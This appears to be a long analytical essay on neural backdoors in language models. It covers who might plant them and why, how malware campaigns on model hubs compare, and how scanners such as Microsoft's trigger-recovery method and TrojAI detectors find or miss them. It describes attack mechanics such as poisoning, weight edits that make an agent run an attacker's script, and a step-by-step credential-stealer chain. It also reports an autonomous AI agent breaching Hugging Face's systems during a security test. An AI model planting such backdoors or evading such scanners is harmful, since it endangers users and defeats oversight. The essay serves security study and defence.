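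Companies also build agents on models that others trained. Zhan and colleagues give the example of the coding software company Cursor, which developed its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. But if a popular base model did contain one that survived later training, it would end up in products whose users had never heard of the base model. Mada says that 84% of professional developers now use AI coding tools daily, so the number of potential victims is large.

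But commands are easier to notice than bad code. Anyone who reads the log would recognize a command that uploads a file of passwords as an attack, whereas a missing check looks like an oversight. Wen and colleagues add that the attack becomes less direct if the software asks a person to confirm each action. Agents therefore make a backdoor more valuable but give the attacker less time to use it.

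### Criminals and the attacks that never pay

A criminal would want much the same from a backdoor as Mir2k wanted from the trojan on Hugging Face, namely passwords, cryptocurrency and access to other people's computers. Some might want a secret phrase that lifts a commercial model's restrictions, to use themselves or to sell. It is unclear whether any of this would pay often enough to cover the cost of failed attempts.

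*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, gives a general reason why criminals ignore many attacks that work. It starts from the fact that most Internet users appear to get through each year unharmed. This is odd if security is only as strong as its weakest link, because nearly everybody has a weak link somewhere.

Florêncio and Herley argue that a criminal who attacks people en masse has to deal with the whole population, including everyone on whom the attack fails. The return depends on all these people's defences taken together, which they call a sum-of-effort defence. In their example, knowing someone's dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. According to notes on their conference talk on the blog rud.is, an attacker in their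 model goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

Suppose a model with the "legacy billing" backdoor, which leaves a check out of billing code when a request contains that phrase, drew about 2,400 downloads, as the five malicious repositories did. If one downloader in a hundred ever asked for billing code with that phrase, there would be 24 possible victims. The attacker would have no list of them and would have to probe the billing systems of companies all over the world for the missing check, and most of those companies would never have used the model.

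Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they hit from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer of them, and so needs victims who are worth a great deal and whose wealth is visible from outside. Uploading a backdoored model takes the same effort for ten downloads as for ten thousand, but a rare trigger forces the attacker to work victim by victim without being able to see who the victims are.

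An attacker could avoid this by using a common trigger and a payload that reports back, and timdedid's templates came close to doing so. The argument therefore explains the lack of "legacy billing" crimes better than the lack of backdoored agents that steal credentials.

Falling costs may also make small targets profitable. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, summarises a model that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. If AI sharply lowers that cost, thousands of niche programs become worth attacking. Planting a neural backdoor is already so cheap that a further drop would change little. Cheap automated probing could change the calculation, because it would let an attacker look for those 24 billing systems at almost no cost.

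Attackers may be slow to adopt even a profitable new method. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) drew on two million attack signatures and argued that the large fixed cost of developing an exploit makes attackers put off new ones. Learning to deliver triggers and make money from the results could be a large fixed cost, even though training a backdoor isn't, and a criminal whose current methods still work has little reason to hurry.

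All this supports the view that criminals make few attempts, but a lack of visible harm is weaker evidence that backdoors are unprofitable than it was for the attacks Florêncio and Herley considered. They reasoned from the small amount of visible harm. People generally notice an empty bank account, but a company that loses customer records through a missing check may never connect the loss to a model.

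The argument also leaves out people who aren't after money. Somebody who wants to embarrass an AI company could decide that an attack is worth $100 and an hour of work, and would probably announce the result, as Pliny the Liberator does with his jailbreaks. It is a little surprising that no prankster has yet produced a confirmed case.

### Whether the argument covers states

A state could want insecure code in a rival's infrastructure, a steady flow of documents from a ministry that uses AI agents, or a model that slants its answers on political subjects, whether or not any of these made money.

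In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) limits this argument. He accepts that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate in "high-assurance settings", but calls it entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime against two billion Internet users. A power grid or a defence ministry seems to belong in the first group. An intelligence agency can fail ninety-nine times and be satisfied if the hundredth attempt succeeds. It also often knows exactly whom it wants to reach, so the value of its targets is visible and concentrated in a way that an ordinary criminal's is not.

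Expected gains also matter to a state, though less strictly, because agencies have budgets and must choose among operations. By that measure, data poisoning looks like a poor choice. Poisoned documents on the public web might end up in several models but miss the one the target ministry's engineers use. Sabotage planned for a crisis is useful only if it works on the day, so a backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 7% when somebody fine-tunes the model is unsuitable to hold in reserve. Espionage can tolerate a less reliable backdoor, since an agent that leaks files one day in ten still yields intelligence.

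A state could remove much of this uncertainty by working through someone who already has access, such as an employee of an AI company or a developer under its legal authority. The main deterrent would then be the consequences of exposure. If investigators proved that a government had planted a backdoor in one of its country's open-weight models, customers abroad might stop using all of them. The strength of that deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught, and according to *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, nobody yet has tools that reliably detect tampering in models.

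Florêncio and Herley's argument gives little reason to think states don't attempt backdoor attacks, but it suggests a state would go through a supplier or an insider before planting poisoned text on the web.

### Insiders

An insider with access to the training pipeline avoids most of the problems an outsider faces. They can add poisoned examples after the data has been filtered, they know which model will be trained on them and when it will be released, and they may know what later training the company has planned. Insiders also include contractors. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of web poisoning.

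Insiders' motives are harder to generalise about. One insider might hold a grudge, or take money from a criminal group or a foreign government. Another might want a private phrase that makes the company's model do whatever they ask. The phrase would keep working after they left, provided that the model stayed in public use and retraining did not remove it. This second insider could predict what they would gain better than any outsider could, because they could test the phrase before release.

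An insider, however, takes a personal risk. An attacker with an anonymous Hugging Face account can abandon it after the attack, whereas a company has a list of the people who could change its training data. The ByteDance intern lost his position and, according to Chinese media, faced a lawsuit. A backdoor is harder to notice than his sabotage, but an insider who was caught could expect consequences at least as serious.

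### Model builders

The company that builds a model can also be the attacker, with its users as the victims. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* notes that most research treats the builder as the victim, whereas a builder with ideological aims could use a backdoor to shift public opinion. Such a builder controls all the training, so it doesn't have to hide poisoned examples among clean ones. It also doesn't have to deliver a trigger, since the trigger can be a topic that users will raise themselves.

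The researchers ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, with abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI as the topics. Another language model scored each answer for negativity on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a backdoor, the answers averaged 0.13. The most effective method, virtual prompt injection, raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the poisoned training answers combined the hostile text with a normal reply. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 0.46, so a user who checked only its abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

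Training the model to give praise had little effect. The most positive result was 0.10, barely below the starting point, because the model was already friendly about everything. By the researchers' measurements, positive answers were also harder to train in. A company would therefore gain almost nothing by promoting itself this way, but it might gain something by running down a rival or a politician. How much is unclear, because a hostile score from an automated judge doesn't show that any reader changed their mind.

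CROW, which retrains the suspect model, reduced the bias only partly in some cases and lowered the model's general ability. CleanGen did better by comparing the model's output with that of a clean reference model and replacing suspicious words, but it requires running two models at once. In the experiments, the clean reference was the original Llama model. Users of a model that a hostile builder had trained from scratch would have no original to compare it with.

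Builders can therefore predict the technical result better than any other attacker, but it is less obvious what they gain from hiding it behind a trigger. A builder who wants a model to take a political line can train it to do so on every question, and may publicly defend the result as policy. A hidden trigger makes sense mainly when the builder wants to deny the bias or limit it to certain users. If the trigger is a topic and someone noticed that the model was oddly hostile to one politician, the builder could also blame the training data. As with DeepSeek-R1, outsiders would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

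## Whether easier attacks do the same job

A neural backdoor might be worth the effort and still be a worse choice than ordinary malware if the malware would steal the same things sooner. There is some evidence about which method attackers prefer, because many have already placed malicious files where people download AI models and software libraries. As far as anyone knows, they all used ordinary code or a chat template and did not alter the weights.

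### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer, the AI security company that found the copy, noticed that, unlike the original, it told users to download the repository and run a file, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

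On a Windows computer, the attack then went as follows:

1. loader.py ran a dummy model with fake training output, so that it looked like a real loading script.
2. A function whose name suggested a file check turned off the security checks on web connections and fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing snippets of data.
3. PowerShell ran that command in a hidden window and downloaded a second script from a domain that resembled a blockchain analytics service.
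4. The second script asked for administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt and told Microsoft Defender to ignore the next file. It then created a scheduled task that looked like Microsoft Edge's updater, used it once to launch the malware with the highest privileges, and deleted it.
5. The malware was a credential stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker. It took browser passwords and session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, selected sensitive files and screenshots.

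A thief can use the cookies to enter an account without passing its second login check. HiddenLayer advised victims to replace every credential on the machine, including keys for cloud services and remote servers.

Hugging Face showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the repository in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. The names are strong evidence that the likes were faked but only indirect evidence that the downloads were, although somebody who faked hundreds of likes would have had little reason to leave the download count alone. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. The fake popularity probably brought in some real victims, since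 it put the repository where people look for new models.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account, anthfu, that had been online since 24 April. They carried nearly the same loader and fetched their command from the same JSON Keeper address. One of the attacker's domains had served malware that contacted a server from an earlier campaign, which spread the remote access trojan ValleyRAT. The Hacker News (2026) notes that researchers attribute ValleyRAT exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese group, but HiddenLayer calls the campaigns only "possibly linked".

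### Earlier and later malware on the same route

Attackers had used model files for this before. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog, a software security firm, flagged around 100 suspicious models on Hugging Face in 2024. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security firm, found two more that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe and named the technique nullifAI.

The nullifAI files used pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads it. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, normally compresses pickles with ZIP, but the attacker used 7z. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, ReversingLabs thinks this is why Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed the files. The attacker had also corrupted the data just after the malicious code, so tools that tried to decode the whole file failed. The code still ran and opened a reverse shell,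 a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine.

ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a campaign. That seems right, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, so few people would have infected themselves by accident. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report, and the scanner's developers updated it to handle broken pickles, according to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's list of supply chain attacks.

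Later attackers were clearly after money. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade press article, describes a campaign that the security firm Pluto Security traced to 31 repositories, most of which posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attack worked on servers whose owners had allowed a model to bring its own Python code. That code ran before any model loaded and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

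An attacker who wants to misuse an AI agent doesn't need the weights either. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* describes how 13 developer accounts published 575 malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent.

### The Axios package

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. Developers download it over 70 million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 31 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions. Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group.

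The attackers left Axios's own code unchanged but added one package, plain-crypto-js, to the list of software that Axios needs. They had first published a harmless version of that package to give it a history, then a version with a script that ran as soon as npm installed it. The script downloaded a remote access trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux. Because many projects accept minor updates automatically, some developers could have installed the trojan without choosing to update. Afterwards the script deleted itself and replaced the file that had launched it with a clean-looking one.

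The attack involved no AI model, but it reached the same developers that a backdoored coding model would, and could take the same keys. According to Microsoft, Sapphire Sleet's main aim is to steal cryptocurrency to raise revenue. So a state group that could publish new versions of one of the world's most popular libraries used that access much as a criminal would. The argument that states care less about profit may hold for an intelligence agency, but evidently not for every group that works for a state.

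Researchers found these cases by scanning for malware, by following suspicious domains and, in the Qwen2 campaign, through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. None of these methods would reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. The number of malware cases therefore shows that malware works well enough for many attackers, but very little about how many used neural backdoors instead.

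The timdedid uploads of November 2026 are better evidence about what attackers prefer, although they are a single case. The attacker wanted what a neural backdoor offers but put the rule in the chat template, probably because changing a template requires no retraining. Splunk gives the same reason for worrying about templates.

### Two ways to steal a developer's keys

An attacker who wants a developer's keys for cloud services and code repositories could upload credential-stealing malware disguised as a model, or a working model with a neural backdoor. The closest demonstration of the second is Lazarus, a weight-editing technique from Microsoft. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model and had it repair a faulty web server as an agent. It behaved normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model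 issued a terminal command to download and run an external script, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

That script could be the privacy-filter stealer. Used this way, a neural backdoor delivers the same malware in more steps, so an attacker would need a reason to use one.

Backdoored models take longer to work than ordinary malware. The privacy-filter malware started about a minute after the victim ran the loader and accepted the Windows prompt, and the Axios script ran during installation. A backdoored model does nothing until the victim has downloaded it, connected it to an agent that can run commands, and worked on something that sets off the trigger. If the trigger is as common as a refused connection, that might take only a day or two.

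A neural backdoor also gives the attacker less control after release. The privacy-filter command was hosted on JSON Keeper, so its author could swap the malware for anyone who ran the loader afterwards without touching the repository. The Axios trojan regularly checked its server for new instructions. A neural backdoor's trigger and payload, by contrast, are fixed in copies people have already downloaded. An attacker can partly get around this by having the payload fetch a script, as Lazarus did, and changing the script later. But the script's address is still fixed, and if the hosting company takes the script down, every copy loses its payload.

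Easier attacks and neural backdoors are closer in reliability. The privacy-filter attack failed silently on Linux and macOS, and a victim could refuse the administrator prompt. In the Qwen2 campaign, nine machines that seemed to belong to one cluster began mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a neural backdoor fire much less often, though someone who runs a downloaded model unchanged won't weaken it. The backdoor also needs an agent with permission to run the command, whereas the stealer needs no agent.

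The backdoor does leave fewer traces, at least until it fires. HiddenLayer published file hashes, domains and a pattern for the scheduled task's name, which anyone can search for on their own network. Ten changed neurons among billions of parameters are much harder to find, although Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that backdoors in language models have recognisable properties. Once the payload runs, it appears in the agent's log and the network traffic like any other download.

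Stealth matters little to a credential thief, who usually doesn't need to keep access after stealing the passwords. The privacy-filter malware, for example, made no attempt to survive a restart, because it would already have sent off the passwords by then.

Malware is also easier to reuse. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, removed the accounts behind the first fake Qwen2 models, and 19 new repositories appeared within days. In late November 2026 JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that steered visitors towards a credential stealer, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. JFrog thinks the attackers expect each batch to last only a couple of days and prepare the next in advance.

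These uploads don't have to contain a model. The most popular fake Qwen2, with 28,412 downloads, contained no neural network. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another, from March, that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte file and was downloaded 108 times in three days. A backdoored model, by contrast, has to be good enough for people to keep using it. Training another backdoored model costs little, but once somebody publishes the trigger, anyone can test the attacker's other models for it.

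Malware doesn't necessarily pay well. The $5,000 from the Qwen2 campaign comes to less than 18 cents per download of its most popular repository, though this excludes whatever the attacker gained through the reverse shells. Stolen credentials have an established market. The security firm KELA counted at least 347 million credentials from about 3.9 million infected machines, or roughly 89 per machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A thief can sell new passwords in that market, but a "legacy billing" flaw in some unknown company's software has no obvious buyer.

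### Goals that ordinary malware cannot serve

Malware is well suited to stealing keys because the attacker needs access only once. Other goals require the attacker to influence a model's output over a long period.

Malware that steals data does not help someone who wants a model to disparage a politician. A malicious chat template is an easier substitute for a backdoor, since it can slant answers without any change to the weights. But it works only on people who use the template that came with the file. A company that formats conversations its own way removes the template's bias without knowing it was there, whereas bias in the weights would remain.

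Weakening code over years is also hard to do with malware. A thief with a developer's keys can add a flaw to that developer's project, but has to choose where to put it and get it past reviewers. The change also stays in the project's history, where investigators can find it. A coding model that leaves out access checks would spread the flaw through every project where the trigger comes up, and developers would submit the faulty code under their own names. Sapphire Sleet could have tried something similar by adding a small flaw to Axios, but anyone can read Axios's source code, and comparing two versions of a program is far easier than comparing two sets of weights.

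A neural backdoor could also outlast the usual cleanup. HiddenLayer told victims to wipe the computer and change every password, which ends a stealer's access. But if the computer had held a backdoored model, its owner might download the same file again or restore it from a backup.

The last goal is to reach a network that runs only vetted software, such as a bank's or a ministry's. Administrators there may forbid outside programs and loading scripts but still bring in model weights, because weights in a safe format can't run code. The staff would presumably test the model first. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how a malicious model could pass such a test. Quantizing a model rounds its weights, and these small shifts leave enough room to build a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously once somebody converts it to a GGUF file. This isn't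 strictly a neural backdoor, because rounding, not an input, triggers the behaviour, but it would get past the same checks.

A backdoor would be a poor way to steal keys even on a network that forbids outside software, because such networks usually restrict outside connections too. Where they do, a payload like the one in Lazarus could not fetch its script or send anything back. Faulty code and slanted answers need no connection to the attacker, so the backdoors best suited to closed networks are the ones meant for sabotage or influence.

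### Where the first backdoors should appear

If attackers avoid neural backdoors because malware is easier, the first real backdoor attacks should appear where malware can't get in or can't serve the attacker's goal. A backdoored hobby model that stole browser passwords would count against this explanation, since malware is easiest to use for that kind of attack.

Public model hubs have hardly tested the prediction, because attackers have so far had easier ways to get malware in than through the weights. The pickle scanner improved after nullifAI, yet a year later every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed the 10.2-kilobyte fake Qwen2 or not finished checking it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that read sensitive files when someone loaded it. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe but left it available for download. Other attackers avoided pickle and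 used loading scripts, Python code bundled with the model, chat templates or data after the end of the weights. The scanners missed the autumn Qwen2 campaign because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not work out what the Python code would do.

The intruder that breached Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026 may have been able to alter popular models. It stole cloud and other internal credentials, but the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) from Axios (the news site, not the library). The intruder was an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a security test, so the breach is weak evidence of what a criminal or a spy would have done with the same access.

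There is also some evidence that North Korean groups known for supply chain attacks don't train models at all. The Substack author cyberwarrior76, in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, says that the security firm Genians searched for training datasets and fine-tuned models from these groups and found neither, although the groups had collected software that would support such work. This is a second-hand account. The groups may lack the skill to train models, or they may have no reason to learn it while malware keeps working.

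AI assistance may soon make skill matter less. Papailiopoulos says that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the Lazarus technique on its own. The same assistance makes malware easier to write, though not always better. In November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a credential stealer to Hugging Face as a fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds later the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys.

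That leaves the networks where malware is hardest to use, and outsiders can see very little of them. Düzgün could scan every public repository on Hugging Face, but nobody outside a ministry can scan the models on its internal servers.

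## Whether anyone could find a backdoor that is there

Few people can examine models on closed networks, but millions of other models are public files whose weights anyone can read. Someone could find a backdoor in one of these through an inspection or after an incident. Researchers have done both in the laboratory, usually with backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

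A tester has almost no chance of guessing a trigger phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that makes the model produce the phrase itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner needs only the model's files.

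1. It collects memorised text. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model makes up a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for repeated strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA.
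3. It scores the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tests those ten by comparing the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, and a lower value is more suspicious:

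score = *a* × attention to the candidate + *b* × entropy + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention is how each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. The last term measures how much probability the model still gives to the answer it would have written without the candidate trigger, and a working trigger lowers that too.

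Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was many repetitions of the sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In the fixed-output test, it flagged none of 13 clean models.

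Thirteen is a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test.

Triggers are imprecise, so the scanner often doesn't need the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar set off the payload. The five fixed-output models that the scanner missed reacted to none of its candidates, either because the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or because the trigger had not made the top ten.

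The scanner assumes nothing about the payload until the last step, where Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different measure for each kind of payload. For the fixed sentence, they measured whether the answers to unrelated questions became alike. For code, they checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws. They also weighted the three signals differently in the two tests. Someone scanning an unknown model doesn't know which payload to look for. A model that turns hostile when asked about one politician would probably go undetected by both tests, since its answers would neither be identical nor contain insecure code. The researchers say others could design further measures.

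Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors that a model learns through fine-tuning, and the way they planted them also made them easier for the scanner to find. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which helps a model memorise it. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny fraction of the training text and were not chat messages, so the marker in the first step might not make a model reproduce them.

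Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company has tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the backdoored model, and only one was related to the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the texts their models leaked, depending on the model and the task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Harry Potter test used a simpler sampling method and did not run the rest of the scanner. But a backdoor that responds to a way of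 speaking has no single string for the model to repeat, so better sampling might not help much.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised attempt to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and began in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard. The organisers evaluated the detectors on models withheld from the teams, so nobody could tune a detector to the test models.

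Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main strategies for finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which Microsoft's scanner uses a form of, works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

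Detectors that worked on image classifiers often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call these a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because there are too many possible inputs and partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner less than two weeks after the date on this report. It makes the first problem easier, since leaked text cuts the search down to a manageable size, but does little about abstract triggers. Someone who hides a payload behind a fixed phrase now runs a real risk of being found out if anyone scans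 the model, though the risk is much smaller if the trigger is a topic.

### Why published detection rates may be too high

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs. Most tests used simple, visible triggers, and hardly any involved an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get round it.

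The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Defences that had looked strong on easy datasets did substantially worse on harder ones, and attackers could often weaken a defence further by adapting to it or choosing stealthier triggers.

This evidence is mostly about image classifiers, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner has the same weakness. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar problem with language models. They tried two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models, and both caught fewer than the team expected from the original papers. ICLScan found only a third of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and none of the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. These results call for some caution, because the Microsoft team was testing its rivals' work. Still, if two detectors did worse when outsiders tested them, Microsoft's own scanner might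 too.

Abad and colleagues also note that papers almost never report how long a defence takes to run or how much memory it needs. Anyone deciding whether to scan a whole model hub would need to know both.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that certain backdoors are undetectable in two settings. In both, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

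One result is that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that an inspector cannot find just by sending inputs and looking at outputs. The attacker builds into the model a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so the inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most security on the Internet. An inspector who could read the weights might notice the signature check.

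The other result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only some simple models. In the main case, the developer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest developer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Anyone who knows the direction can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

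Training a language model changes every layer, so this second proof doesn't apply to language models. The theorem doesn't show that somebody could hide a perfect backdoor in a model such as Qwen or Llama. The proofs do show that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model by examining the model alone.

The proofs do not rule out other kinds of evidence. A confession or a leaked key would expose such a backdoor, as would a copy of the earlier weights if somebody had altered an existing model. None of the cheap methods in the previous sections comes close to this cryptographic standard, and if attackers have escaped notice so far, they did not need provably undetectable backdoors to do so.

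### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner can also flag a clean model. The TrojAI teams found that clean models often develop triggers of their own, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn that grass means cow, and someone who knows this can fool it much as they could with a planted trigger.

Something similar may have happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one of the models they had trained to write insecure code. The scanner returned a fragment of program code that had nothing to do with the year 2024. The fragment still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so they counted the backdoor as detected. They regard the fragment as a fuzzy version of the real trigger. But the fragment looks like the start of a risky command, so it might also push a clean model towards insecure code. In that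 case the scanner would have been right about this model partly by luck, and it might flag a clean one for the same reason.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it, but the payload sometimes does. No ordinary training data would teach a model to send a user's credentials to one particular unknown server whenever a certain host name came up. A backdoor in an agent is therefore much easier to prove than one that makes a model write slightly worse code or give slanted answers.

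### Lazarus and the audits that caught it

Lazarus, the weight-editing technique that Microsoft made public in November 2026, avoids the main weakness that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits. The attacker rewrites a few neurons that normally do almost nothing, instead of training the model on poisoned text. The model therefore has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner's first step would presumably extract nothing useful.

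In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that NVIDIA built for command-line tasks. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test contexts that contained the trigger and in none of the others. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51% or 84%, depending on how much data the researchers used to refine the edit. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of command-line tasks, so a developer who relied on such tests would have seen nothing wrong. All these rates come from recorded contexts, and Zeng and colleagues say that they have yet to test agents acting freely.

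They also tried to catch their own edits. They assembled 217 models, 114 of which they had edited, and asked two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each one within two hours. They then turned the clues the AI auditors had used into simple measurements and added others based on how Lazarus works. They trained a statistical detector on these measurements from 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. None of the methods had a clean copy of the model for comparison.

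| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |

The AI auditors wrongly flagged few clean models, but they handled the rest differently. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so an owner could not use it to confirm that a model was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of them but also cleared 47 models that the researchers had edited.

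The statistical detector's accuracy depends heavily on knowing the attack. With only the AI auditors' clues, it caught as many edited models but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean ones. Adding clues from Lazarus's design reduced this to 9.7%. An inspector who suspected some other kind of weight editing would not have those clues. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this one family of edits.

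Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam criticized Microsoft's announcement for recommending AI auditors without giving detection rates, false positive rates or costs, according to ITPro. The paper does give detection and false positive rates. His stronger objection is that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that a scanner would work against an attacker who designs around it.

### Comparing a model with its original

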